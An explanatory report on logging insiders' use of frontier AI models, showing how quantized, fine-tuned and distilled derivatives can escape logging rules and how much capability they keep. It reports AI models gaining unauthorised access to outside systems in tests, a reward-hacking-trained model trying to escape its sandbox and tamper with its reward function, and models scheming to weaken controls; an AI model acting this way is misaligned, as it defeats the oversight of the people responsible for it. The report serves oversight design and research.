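# Usage logging and derivative models: fine-tuned, distilled and quantized versions of frontier AI models

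## What is usage logging, and why might a derivative model fall outside it?

Usage logging means recording, each time someone runs an AI model, who ran it, when, the input and the output. Companies that sell access to models commonly do this for billing and to catch abuse by customers. Some researchers argue that these companies should also log use by insiders, because insiders can reach models that the public cannot, sometimes in versions without the usual safeguards. Insiders here are everyone with authorised access inside the developer, including its executives.

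A logging rule has to specify which models it covers, which is hard because developers rarely keep only one version of a model. They compress it, train it further for particular jobs, and use its answers to train smaller models. A model made from another model's weights or trained on its outputs is called a derivative, and the original is called the parent. If a rule covers only the parent, an insider might run a derivative with much of the same ability without leaving an entry in the log.

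### Weights, checkpoints and hashes

A large language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can have hundreds of billions of them, stored in one or more very large files. Training adjusts the weights in small steps over weeks or months, and engineers save a full copy, called a checkpoint, at intervals. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in February 2026 the company, which develops the Claude models, noticed that a model in training was learning to game its rewards, discarded three days of work and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. So even before release, a model exists as a series of slightly different files.

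Running a model is called inference. Serving software loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, takes in a prompt and produces the output piece by piece. This software also produces the usage log. The weights contain no record of who has run them. If the same weights run on another machine under other software, they give the same kind of answers, but a log exists there only if that software keeps one.

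Engineers can use a cryptographic hash to identify exactly which checkpoint a rule or an audit refers to. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. If one bit of the file changes, the new hash bears no visible relation to the old one, and nobody has published a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who recorded a checkpoint's hash in March can therefore hash the file on the server in June to confirm that it hasn't changed.

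Hashes can also make a log tamper-evident, so that later changes or deletions show. The software hashes each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂), h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃), and so on,

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the log entries, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining one string to the end of another. Suppose an administrator later edits entry 500. Its hash changes, which changes the hash of entry 501, and so on to the end of the log. Anyone who wrote down the final hash before the edit can recompute the chain and see that it no longer matches. A deletion shows up in the same way.

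An administrator who controls the entire log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash, so the scheme works only if someone outside that administrator's control holds a recent hash. The chain also protects only the entries that the software wrote, so it can't reveal a run that was never logged.

### Why log the people who build the models?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. It argues in detail that a small group or one person could seize power with the help of AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as cyber offence, weapons development and political strategy. They acknowledged that AI in April 2025 fell far short of this, and their argument depends on someone building such systems.

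One route they describe is exclusive access. Rivals could keep each other in check if everybody had the same AI, but access tends to narrow. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and as models become more dangerous, even ordinary employees may lose access to the full version. These restrictions may well not apply to the most senior people. A chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use on grounds of productivity or legal liability, a head of state could cite national security, and employees would find either demand hard to resist.

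Such a person would want a guardrail-free model, which complies with any request because nobody trained it to refuse or because somebody removed its refusals. These models already exist, mostly for good reasons. Forethought noted in 2025 that employees of AI companies had "helpful-only" models with few safety guardrails, and Anthropic lets evaluators test models with reduced cyber safeguards because the safeguards would otherwise obscure what the models can do. Because a guardrail-free model doesn't refuse requests, the record of its use is one of the few checks left.

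Logs can also reveal misuse that refusals miss. A plan to take power would break down into requests that each look innocent. Lobbying is legal, and finding a software flaw is the first step towards both repairing and exploiting it. The pattern may emerge only over many sessions, and only to a reviewer who knows the user's job. So Forethought recommends that developers log use systematically and later review it against each user's role and duties. One option for ambiguous work, such as research on how models come to misbehave, is to allow it by default and examine the log later. Where a developer keeps a powerful capability to itself, Forethought wants several trusted parties to receive the logs and transcripts.

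Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made nearly the same demand for a different reason. In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025), he pointed out that companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse safety test results, which would give a model with aims of its own a chance to weaken the controls around it. He compared AI developers to biology labs handling pathogens, where a lapse inside can harm people outside. Based on public materials, he judged that internal use was largely unmonitored, and he advised readers to assume this of any company that had not specifically said otherwise. At a minimum, he wanted companies to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming and follow up on what they find. He thought they would probably soon need real-time controls that can intervene during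 an interaction.

Both arguments are reasons to keep the same record, but the record needs different protection in each case. If the suspect is the model, the company can keep its own log, provided the model cannot write to it. If the suspect may be an executive, who could order the log deleted, tamper-evidence and copies held outside the company matter much more. A scheming model also has to find a gap in the logging, while an executive or a senior engineer might create one by approving a new version of the model that no rule mentions.

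Forethought concedes that logging takes time to build, can slow staff down, and creates documents that a court can subpoena. A determined leader might also switch it off. Forethought replies that many would-be usurpers are probably opportunists who would act only if the means fell into their hands, and that a leader will find it harder to justify removing a control that imposes little burden. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that other people would notice the removal. They would have no removal to notice if the log stayed on but had never covered the version in use.

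### What developers say about logging their own staff

Adler's advice to assume the worst now needs some qualification, at least for Anthropic, which has described its internal monitoring at some length. According to its published contents list, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had sections on monitoring proposed changes to shared code and on automatic "offline" monitoring of staff use of Claude Code, its coding agent. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, and offline monitoring examines the transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has an appendix on monitoring of internal use, which distinguishes checks after the fact from measures that can block an action, such as isolated computing environments and classifiers. Anthropic also lists automated monitoring of internal use among its evidence on alignment in a 2026 system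 card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

On 31 August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage" and was building controls on internal inference to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. This is real progress on what Adler described, but "most" leaves some agentic usage unmonitored. "Agentic" may not cover an employee who simply asks a model for advice, which matters in a scenario about political strategy. It is also unclear whether "frontier" includes a small model that learned from a frontier one. And if employees can accidentally run agents with weaker protections, then the protections apply to particular ways of accessing a model rather than to the model itself.

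The August report also disclosed that an employee's AI use was neither logged nor covered by automated monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists this lapse as a case of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Outsiders cannot easily tell how large the remaining gaps are. In an earlier 2026 report on its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained that it redacts details that would raise the risk of misuse or reveal commercial secrets, though its technical staff and some outside reviewers can read them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as a best guess that the risk from misaligned models was low. However, examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was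 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot exercise in which METR assessed the risks from agents that the companies use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text that the models write before they answer. This scrutiny of the models is useful, but it is not a standing record of what each employee did with them.

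Stored records let Anthropic identify cases that summer in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it realised that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training environments and elsewhere. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the search found nothing else as serious.

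The January incident came to light, seven months late, because the transcripts still existed. The company had gone wrong in selecting which records were relevant, before anyone read them. A log of staff use has the same weak point. If reviewers pull every session that ran a certain model, they will miss the sessions that ran a copy of it under another label.

### Where derivatives come in

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. In its discussion of information security, Forethought says that any fine-tuning could produce a model that no longer follows its developer's rules, because it has lost its guardrails or gained a hidden loyalty to someone. Technical staff fine-tune models constantly as a normal part of their work. Locking away the known guardrail-free versions is not enough if hundreds of people can make a new one. Forethought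 tentatively suggests logging fine-tuning itself.

Quantization and distillation, like fine-tuning, produce derivative models. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits each, so the model takes up less memory and costs less to run. In distillation, one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher.

Nearly all work on derivative models is routine. Companies quantize models because chips are expensive, fine-tune them to write better code or handle a customer's documents, and distil them to offer a cheaper and faster product. Safety research also needs derivatives, including some alarming ones. In 2026 Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed training environments, which rewarded or at least allowed cheating, to see what would happen without its usual quality control. In simulations the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked simulated infrastructure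 and tampered with its own reward function. A reviewer who saw only that a member of staff had built and run such a model might reasonably be alarmed, even though the work was legitimate research. A rule that treated every derivative as suspect would overwhelm reviewers with ordinary engineering work and give impatient staff a good argument for scrapping the rule.

In a hypothetical example, a developer's staff make three derivatives, D1, D2 and D3, from a parent model, M.

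| Model | How staff made it | Weights | Storage | Operations spent on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Trained from scratch | 400 billion, 16 bits each | 800 GB | 1.2×10²⁶ |
| D1 | Quantized M to 4 bits | 400 billion, 4 bits each | about 200 GB | almost none beyond M's |
| D2 | Fine-tuned M | 400 billion, 16 bits each | 800 GB | 10²² beyond M's |
| D3 | Trained a new model on M's outputs | 40 billion, 16 bits each | 80 GB | 10²⁴ |

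The last column gives training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and the usual measure of a model's scale in AI law. Fine-tuning D2 took 1/12,000 as much compute as training M, and training D3 took 1/120 as much. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). By that rule, M was trained on about 50 trillion tokens, D2 was fine-tuned on about 4 billion, and D3 was trained on about 4 trillion.

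If M generated all 4 trillion of those tokens from scratch, at about two operations per weight for each token, it performed about 3.3×10²⁴ operations, more than three times as many as training D3 took. A log of M's use would show this very large job, but not what anyone did with D3 afterwards.

D1 is the clearest case. M's weights alone take up ten chips with 80 GB of memory each, while D1's fit on three. The smaller size is a very good reason to make D1, but it also lets D1 run in more places than M can, and each new place needs its own log.

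Suppose the developer has promised to log every use of the weights with a particular hash, the hash of M. None of the three derivatives matches it, because D1 has rounded versions of M's weights, D2 has slightly shifted ones, and D3 has none of them. A copy of M in which one weight out of 400 billion differed in its last bit would also fail to match, even though no user could tell it from the original. A hash shows only whether two files are identical, but a logging rule for powerful models depends on how similar the models are in what they can do.

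## How much capability survives quantization and fine-tuning?

Researchers usually compare two models' capabilities by running both on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A derivative's capability retention is its score divided by its parent's score. If the parent solves 80 tasks and the derivative solves 76, retention is 95%. The ratio depends on the scoring, though. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing earns about 25%, so a fall from 85% to 55% is 65% retention on the raw scores but 50% after subtracting 25 points from each score.

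Large models quantized to 4 bits per weight usually keep more than 95% of their parent's score. There is no typical figure for fine-tuning, because it is meant to change the model and can make it better or worse than its parent.

### How quantization works

The simplest method is round-to-nearest, which Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, describe before turning to more careful ones. The software takes a small group of weights, often 128, and finds the smallest and the largest. With b bits per weight it can divide the range between them into 2ᵇ − 1 equal steps. The size of a step is the scale, s:

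s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

The software also picks a whole number z, the zero point, to stand for a weight of zero. It then replaces each weight w with a whole number q:

q = round(w/s) + z

The file stores one q for each weight but only one s and one z for the whole group. When the model runs, the software approximates each weight w as s(q − z).

For example, a group might have only five weights, ranging from −0.30 to 0.45, quantized to 4 bits. Four bits give 15 steps across that range, so the step size is s = 0.75/15 = 0.05 and the zero point is z = 0.30/0.05 = 6.

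| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight, w | −0.30 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Stored number, q | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| Recovered weight, s(q − z) | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

No weight has moved by more than half a step, or 0.025. At 2 bits the steps would be 0.25 wide, and −0.12 and 0.07 would both round to zero. Rounding can't be undone, because many different original weights round to the same q.

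A model tolerates rounding because each of its internal results is a sum of thousands of products, and many of the small errors cancel out. Outliers cause more trouble, because one very large weight stretches the range and makes the steps coarser for all the weights rounded with it. The software therefore rounds weights in small groups to limit the effect. Better methods such as GPTQ also run sample text through the model and adjust the weights to compensate for the rounding.

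The parent model M from the earlier example needs 800 GB at two bytes per weight and 200 GB at half a byte, plus some room for the scales. *QATFactory* (2026), which describes software for training quantized models, reports that two common 4-bit formats use 4.25 and 4.5 bits per weight including the scales. At those rates M needs 213 or 225 GB, which still fits on three 80 GB chips. Developers also tend to leave some sensitive layers at higher precision. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a real model of similar size, with 375 billion weights, that takes up about 230 GB in its 4-bit version.

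### What benchmarks show at 4 bits

Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which anyone can download and which have 8, 70 or 405 billion weights. They compared the 16-bit originals with two kinds of 8-bit version and one with 4-bit weights. On an older set of tests, including school maths and general knowledge, the 4-bit versions kept 98.7%, 99.5% and almost exactly 100% of the original's average score, from the smallest model to the largest. On a harder set, scored so that guessing earns nothing, they kept 96.1%, 97.4% and 98.9%. After quantization, the largest model ran acceptably on four chips instead of 16.

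The quantized versions of the two larger models also gave much the same answers as the originals. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity of meaning averaged 0.96 and word overlap averaged 0.7. Someone who asked D1, the 4-bit copy of M, for advice would probably get M's advice in slightly different words.

Many of these tests need only short answers, whereas reasoning models write thousands of words of working first, and rounding errors could build up along the way. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested such models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on maths, science and programming in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025). With 4-bit weights, the average score of a 32-billion-weight model fell by 0.8 points and that of the smallest model by 1.4. At 3 bits, the losses were 3.2 and 10.7 points.

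Quantization reduced scores more on harder problems. With both the weights and the intermediate results rounded to 4 bits, the 32-billion-weight model lost nothing on primary-school maths but 4.2 points on competition maths. Training history also seemed to matter. At 3 bits, a model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which training rewards successful attempts, lost 15 points on competition maths, while a model of the same size that had learned from a stronger model's outputs lost 10. This compares only two models, but it is a reason not to assume that every frontier model will compress with as little loss as Llama 3.1 did.

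Liu and colleagues also found that file size is a poor guide to ability. A 3-bit model with 32 billion weights beat a 16-bit model with 7 billion by around 17% on a programming test, though both took up roughly 14.5 GB.

Newer and bigger models show similarly small losses. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says its model needs at least 646 GB of memory to serve at 8 bits and 370 GB at 4 bits, and the 4-bit version kept 99.0% of the 8-bit version's average score over eleven tests. With 4-bit weights, *K2-Horizon*'s 375-billion-weight model lost an average of 0.74 points over three tests when its intermediate results were also in 4 bits, and gained 0.75 when they stayed at 16 bits. The effect of the 4-bit weights alone was therefore too small to tell from chance.

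### Long tasks and agents

The power-seeking scenarios that motivate logging involve agents that work for hours, and such an agent has many more chances to go wrong than a model answering one question. The broadest recent comparison, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* by the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026), compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a model with 120 billion weights on 36 benchmarks, several of which tested it as an agent. The 4-bit version kept a median of 99.62% of the 16-bit version's score. On SWE-bench Pro, where agents solve real software problems, the 16-bit version scored 51.8% and the 4-bit version scored 51.3%.

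NVIDIA's engineers warned that a median can hide a specific weakness. Versions with 4-bit weights lost about 3 points, well beyond the noise, on a test where the model must pick the right passage out of several nearly identical ones in a long text. Their scores on other long-document tests barely changed.

Quantization can also make a model err more often without much changing its final score. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated customer-service conversations, 456 for each version of a model. In telephone-company conversations, Google's Gemma-4-31B succeeded 66.7% of the time at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, a difference small enough to be chance. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these were mistakes that the 16-bit version also made, but less often. The benchmark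 allows ten failed tool calls in a conversation, so the model usually recovered. Recounting the results with only two failures allowed widened the gap between the versions from 1.3 to 16.7 points. Another model family, Qwen-3.6, rarely called nonexistent tools at 16 bits, and the rate did not rise significantly at 4 bits.

So a 4-bit agent may do as well as the unquantized model when it can retry, but worse when one wrong step ends the attempt. That difference matters for a task like breaking into a monitored network, though none of these studies tested such a task.

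Smaller studies are less conclusive than they appear. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found no statistically significant loss in 4-bit coding agents on 115 competition problems. With one quantization method, however, their largest model went from solving 13.9% of the problems to 10.7%, retaining only 77% of its original score. With so few problems solved, the test could easily miss a real loss. A smaller model in the same study kept its accuracy but worked differently. Before quantization it solved 17 problems without running any code, but afterward it solved none that way and relied on testing and revising.

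The choice of scoring can reverse a result. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit agents on twenty tasks in which tools temporarily failed. For one model and prompt, the 4-bit version was 17.5 points ahead when Hu scored each version only on tasks it could complete without faults. Scoring both on the same tasks gave a tie, and counting success over the whole process put the 8-bit version 28.3 points ahead. A developer that wanted to play down a derivative's ability could take some advantage of this when choosing its test.

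### Below 4 bits

With fewer than 4 bits, the quantization method matters at least as much as the number of bits. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) compares quantized versions of Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks that each take an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes on average. Kim, of Nari Labs, tested the company's own versions and took the other results from Unsloth, which also publishes quantized models. Nari Labs and Unsloth used different agent software, so the last column compares each version with the 16-bit original under the same software.

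| Version | Bits per weight | Tasks solved | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Kim's software | 16 | 44 | 100% |
| NariQ | 3.0 | 47 | 107% |
| NariQ | 2.5 | 46 | 105% |
| NariQ | 2.0 | 33 | 75% |
| Original, Unsloth's software | 16 | 45.7 | 100% |
| GSQ-RCO | 3.0 | 29 | 63% |
| EXL3 | 2.91 | 11 | 24% |
| Unsloth | 2.85 | 33 | 72% |

At around 3 bits, retention for the same parent model ranged from 24% to 107%. The figures above 100% are noise, since Kim gave each version one attempt per task. Kim was also testing the company's product on a single model, so others need to repeat the result. But the method is plausible. Many quantization methods tune their rounding on short pieces of web text, while Kim used records of the original model working as an agent and counted only the words that model wrote.

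Short tests missed most of the damage in the older versions. The GSQ-RCO model in the table scored 96.9% on competition maths, compared with 97.7% for the original, but solved far fewer long tasks.

If Kim's method worked as well on M, which is about fifteen times larger, a 2.5-bit copy would take up about 125 GB and fit on two chips instead of ten.

Further training can also restore much of the capability lost in quantization. In *Right On Q* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion weights averaged 67.6 on nine tests. Quantizing it to 3 bits with plain GPTQ cut the average to 16.1, while a method that retrains the quantized model on reasoning it has generated itself reached 60.8. At 2 bits, GPTQ scored 2.5 and the retraining method 45.2. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that direct conversion to one 4-bit format noticeably reduced quality, and that the developers repaired the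 loss with further training. A compressed copy's poor score therefore reflects only one conversion, and someone who still has the original model might get a better result from another.

### Models that start out in 4 bits

Some developers release their models with most of the weights in 4 bits, so a 4-bit file is not necessarily a copy of a better model. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists several leading open-weight models released this way, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot made the Kimi model with quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the model learns to work with the rounded values.

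Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights (Kimi, 2026), and the model card reproduced in *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* again lists 4-bit weights and quantization-aware training. Even at 4 bits each, its weights need about 1.4 terabytes, far more than M needs at 16 bits.

NVIDIA has gone further and used a 4-bit format during initial training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the company kept to this approach for the whole run. Its engineers had tried switching to 8 bits near the end, but this improved the model's predictions of its training text without improving its scores on tasks. For a larger model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), they took copies from three points in the run and continued training them in 16 bits for comparison. Training loss, the measure of prediction error, differed by less than 0.4% on average.

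An auditor who searched a developer's servers for low-precision files would therefore find some original models as well as quantized copies. The number of bits indicates only how a file stores its weights, so someone still has to record where those weights came from.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

In full fine-tuning every weight may change, so fine-tuning M produces another 800 GB file.

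Low-rank adaptation, usually called LoRA, is much lighter. It leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67.1 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they contain 262,144 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. The product BA has the same shape as W and can change every weight in it. Each row of the change must be a weighted sum of the 16 rows of A, but this still allows enough change for many kinds of fine-tuning.

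If all of M's weights were in matrices of this shape and engineers adapted every one, the B and A matrices would hold about 1.6 billion numbers. At 16 bits each, these would take up 3.1 GB, which fits on a memory stick. Engineers can add BA to W permanently and save a complete new model, or they can keep the small file separate and have the server apply it while M runs. In the second case, M's file and its hash stay the same, even though the model that answers is no longer M.

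Engineers can also combine the two techniques by training an adapter on top of a 4-bit copy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about reinforcement learning after initial training, compared this with 16-bit training for a model with 32 billion weights. Over four repeated runs, the versions trained in 4 bits averaged 52.5% on competition maths and the 16-bit versions averaged 50.0%. The test had only 30 problems, so this difference means little. The book also retracts an earlier draft's finding that 16-bit training was 6.7 points better, which came from a single run. On this evidence, someone who had only D1 could fine-tune it about as well as M.

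### What fine-tuning does to a model

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal while barely changing some of the weights involved. NVIDIA's engineers examined what determines whether Nemotron 3.5 Super stops or continues writing, before and after reinforcement learning. The part of the network that uses the model's internal state to determine this changed by no more than 1%, yet the model's stopping behaviour changed significantly.

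Models also learn to refuse dangerous requests through training. NVIDIA taught its model safety in the same round of fine-tuning as reasoning and chat. Later training can weaken this behaviour, deliberately or by accident, so Forethought treats any fine-tuning as a possible source of models without guardrails. In an Anthropic experiment, flawed training environments shifted a model's behaviour so far that it attacked simulated infrastructure. Benchmarks of ability may miss these changes, because a model that has stopped refusing can still score the same on maths and coding.

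Fine-tuning can also damage abilities it wasn't meant to change. After NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on software engineering with texts of up to 256,000 tokens, its score on a test with a million tokens of text was 33.5. Another 9 billion tokens of training brought the score back to 81.0. *What Broke & Why* reports that full fine-tuning lowered a 14-billion-weight model's scores when reasoning at length by 10.8 points in one number format and 23.6 in another. Kim saw a smaller instance of the problem after tuning only the scales of a 2-bit model on coding work. The model scored 77.3% on competition maths, and mixing in general material raised that to 86.0%.

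These losses are a weak reason to exempt fine-tuned models from a logging rule. A model that has become worse at searching million-token documents may be just as useful as before for writing malicious code. NVIDIA also repaired the loss in its model with fewer than 10 billion tokens, compared with the trillion it had used in an earlier training stage.

Fine-tuning can also make a derivative better than its parent. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published methods for improving finished models, such as fine-tuning, access to tools and better prompts. For each method, it estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than twentyfold, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original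 training. The review ran no experiments, and each estimate applies to particular benchmarks, so a fivefold gain at using a web browser doesn't imply the same gain on other tasks.

Nemotron 3.5 Super is a more recent example, with measurements at each stage. NVIDIA started from the weights of the older Nemotron 3 Super and trained them on the outputs of a larger model. It then trained the resulting model on 100 billion tokens, a tenth of them chosen to improve its ability in Indian languages. Scores on five tests in those languages rose by 5.0 to 9.8 points, and scores did not fall on the English tests that the engineers checked.

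The next training stage used 65 billion tokens of software engineering data. In a controlled comparison, this raised the share of DeepSWE tasks solved at the first attempt from 6.4% to 10.4%. On another set of software tasks, with one particular agent program, the score rose from 48.4% to 61.8%. The model has 12 billion weights active for each token, so this stage took about 4.7×10²¹ operations by the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token. That is less than half the compute used to fine-tune the hypothetical D2.

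The finished Nemotron 3.5 Super outscored the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra on SWE-bench Pro while using about 4.6 times fewer active weights. Fine-tuning was only partly responsible, because learning from a larger model's outputs also contributed. Still, a developer that had tested only the older Super would have underestimated what its descendant could do, and the same is true of M and D2.

Quantization might give a derivative another kind of advantage, because a faster model can make more attempts at a task in the same time. NVIDIA found that its 4-bit model produced 2.43 times as much output as the 16-bit one on the same hardware in an interactive agent workload. It also found that letting several agents attempt a task in parallel and check the results raised the DeepSWE score from 24.6% to 34.5%. NVIDIA didn't test whether using a 4-bit model's extra speed for more attempts would more than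 make up for its small loss in accuracy. That seems likely on tasks where success is easy to check, in which case an insider with a fixed number of chips would get more done with D1 than with M.

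## How much capability passes to a model distilled from another's outputs?

D3, the small model that staff trained on M's outputs, contains none of M's weights. D3's share of M's ability depends mainly on its size, what its makers asked M to produce, and the test used to measure it. Among the best-documented distilled models, which date from 2025, one with about a twentieth as many weights as its teacher scored 87% to 97% as high as the teacher in maths, science and programming. The smallest scored only 26% as high in programming.

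### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, at Google, named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They suspected that others had been slow to explore it because they identified a model's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how a different model could hold the same knowledge. They suggested thinking of knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A logging rule that names one set of weights is still based on the older idea that a model's knowledge is its weights.

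A model gives each possible answer a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities, q:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. Suppose a teacher has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and only three words are possible:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, z | 10 | 5 | 0 |
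| Probability at T = 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| Probability at T = 5 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

An ordinary training text shows only that the word after "The capital of Australia is" is "Canberra". The teacher's probabilities also show that "Sydney" is a much more likely mistake than "Tuesday", which tells the student something about how the teacher generalises. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of the wrong words are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Engineers therefore increase them by raising the temperature for both teacher and student during training, and return the student to 1 afterwards.

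Training reduces a weighted sum of two errors:

L = (1 − λ)·L_text + λ·T²·L_teacher

L_text grows when the student gives the correct word a low probability, and L_teacher grows when the student's softened probabilities move away from the teacher's. λ sets the balance between them. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a much lower weight on the correct answers than on the teacher's probabilities. Raising the temperature T shrinks the teacher term's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies that term by T² to compensate.

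"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes a large network that misread 67 handwritten digits in a standard test set and a smaller one that misread 146 after ordinary training. When the smaller network, the student, also learned from the probabilities produced by the large one, its teacher, it misread 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted one number in the student, its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" when looking at other digits. Recognising digits is much simpler than what language models do, and the researchers chose the adjustment using the test set. Still, the result suggests that leaving an ability out of the training data doesn't guarantee that the student will lack it.

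This form of distillation needs a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, at every position in the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the probabilities for D3's 4 trillion training tokens would take up 800,000 terabytes. Engineers usually keep only the largest few probabilities or run the teacher alongside the student during training. Running the teacher requires its weights, which insiders have and customers of a closed model don't.

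### Learning from text alone

In a simpler method that is now common, developers prompt one model to generate outputs and train another on them, as Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). The student learns to predict this text as it would any other. It doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, and it can have a different vocabulary and design.

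A single word of text carries less information than the teacher's probabilities for every possible word, but the teacher can write a lot of text. The most useful text is often a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer, because it shows the student how to reach the answer. Some developers hide their models' traces from customers for this reason. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), users it linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek worked around this by giving Claude an answer and asking it to write the reasoning that might have led to it.

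The same accounts had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that another model could learn from the grades through reinforcement learning. A teacher can also write the practice tasks. A student trained in these ways may never copy the teacher's sentences, but its ability still depends partly on the teacher's judgement.

### How close students come to their teachers

DeepSeek published the standard example of distillation in January 2025, using its 671-billion-weight reasoning model, R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company generated 800,000 text samples with R1 and fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the smaller models.

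| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
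| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

AIME is a hard mathematics competition for school students, and MATH-500 is an easier set of competition problems. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. All scores are percentages.

On the easier maths test, even the smallest student model kept 86% of R1's score, but on AIME it kept 36%. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, it kept 47% of R1's raw score but only 19% after correcting for guessing. An auditor who tested small student models only on easy problems would badly misjudge the differences between them.

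Each student got some of its ability from its starting model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several of these models and found that the 7-billion-weight student scored 52.3% on AIME 2024 and its starting model 20.7%. By this measure, training on the teacher's text closed a little over half the gap to R1. At 32 billion weights, DeepSeek found that training the starting model directly with reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0%, while training it on R1's text brought it to 72.6%.

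A student can also improve after distillation through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek left this step out to isolate the effect of the teacher's text, but other developers soon added it. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a version of the 32-billion-weight student that reached 79.7% on AIME 2024 after this training, nearly matching R1's 79.8%.

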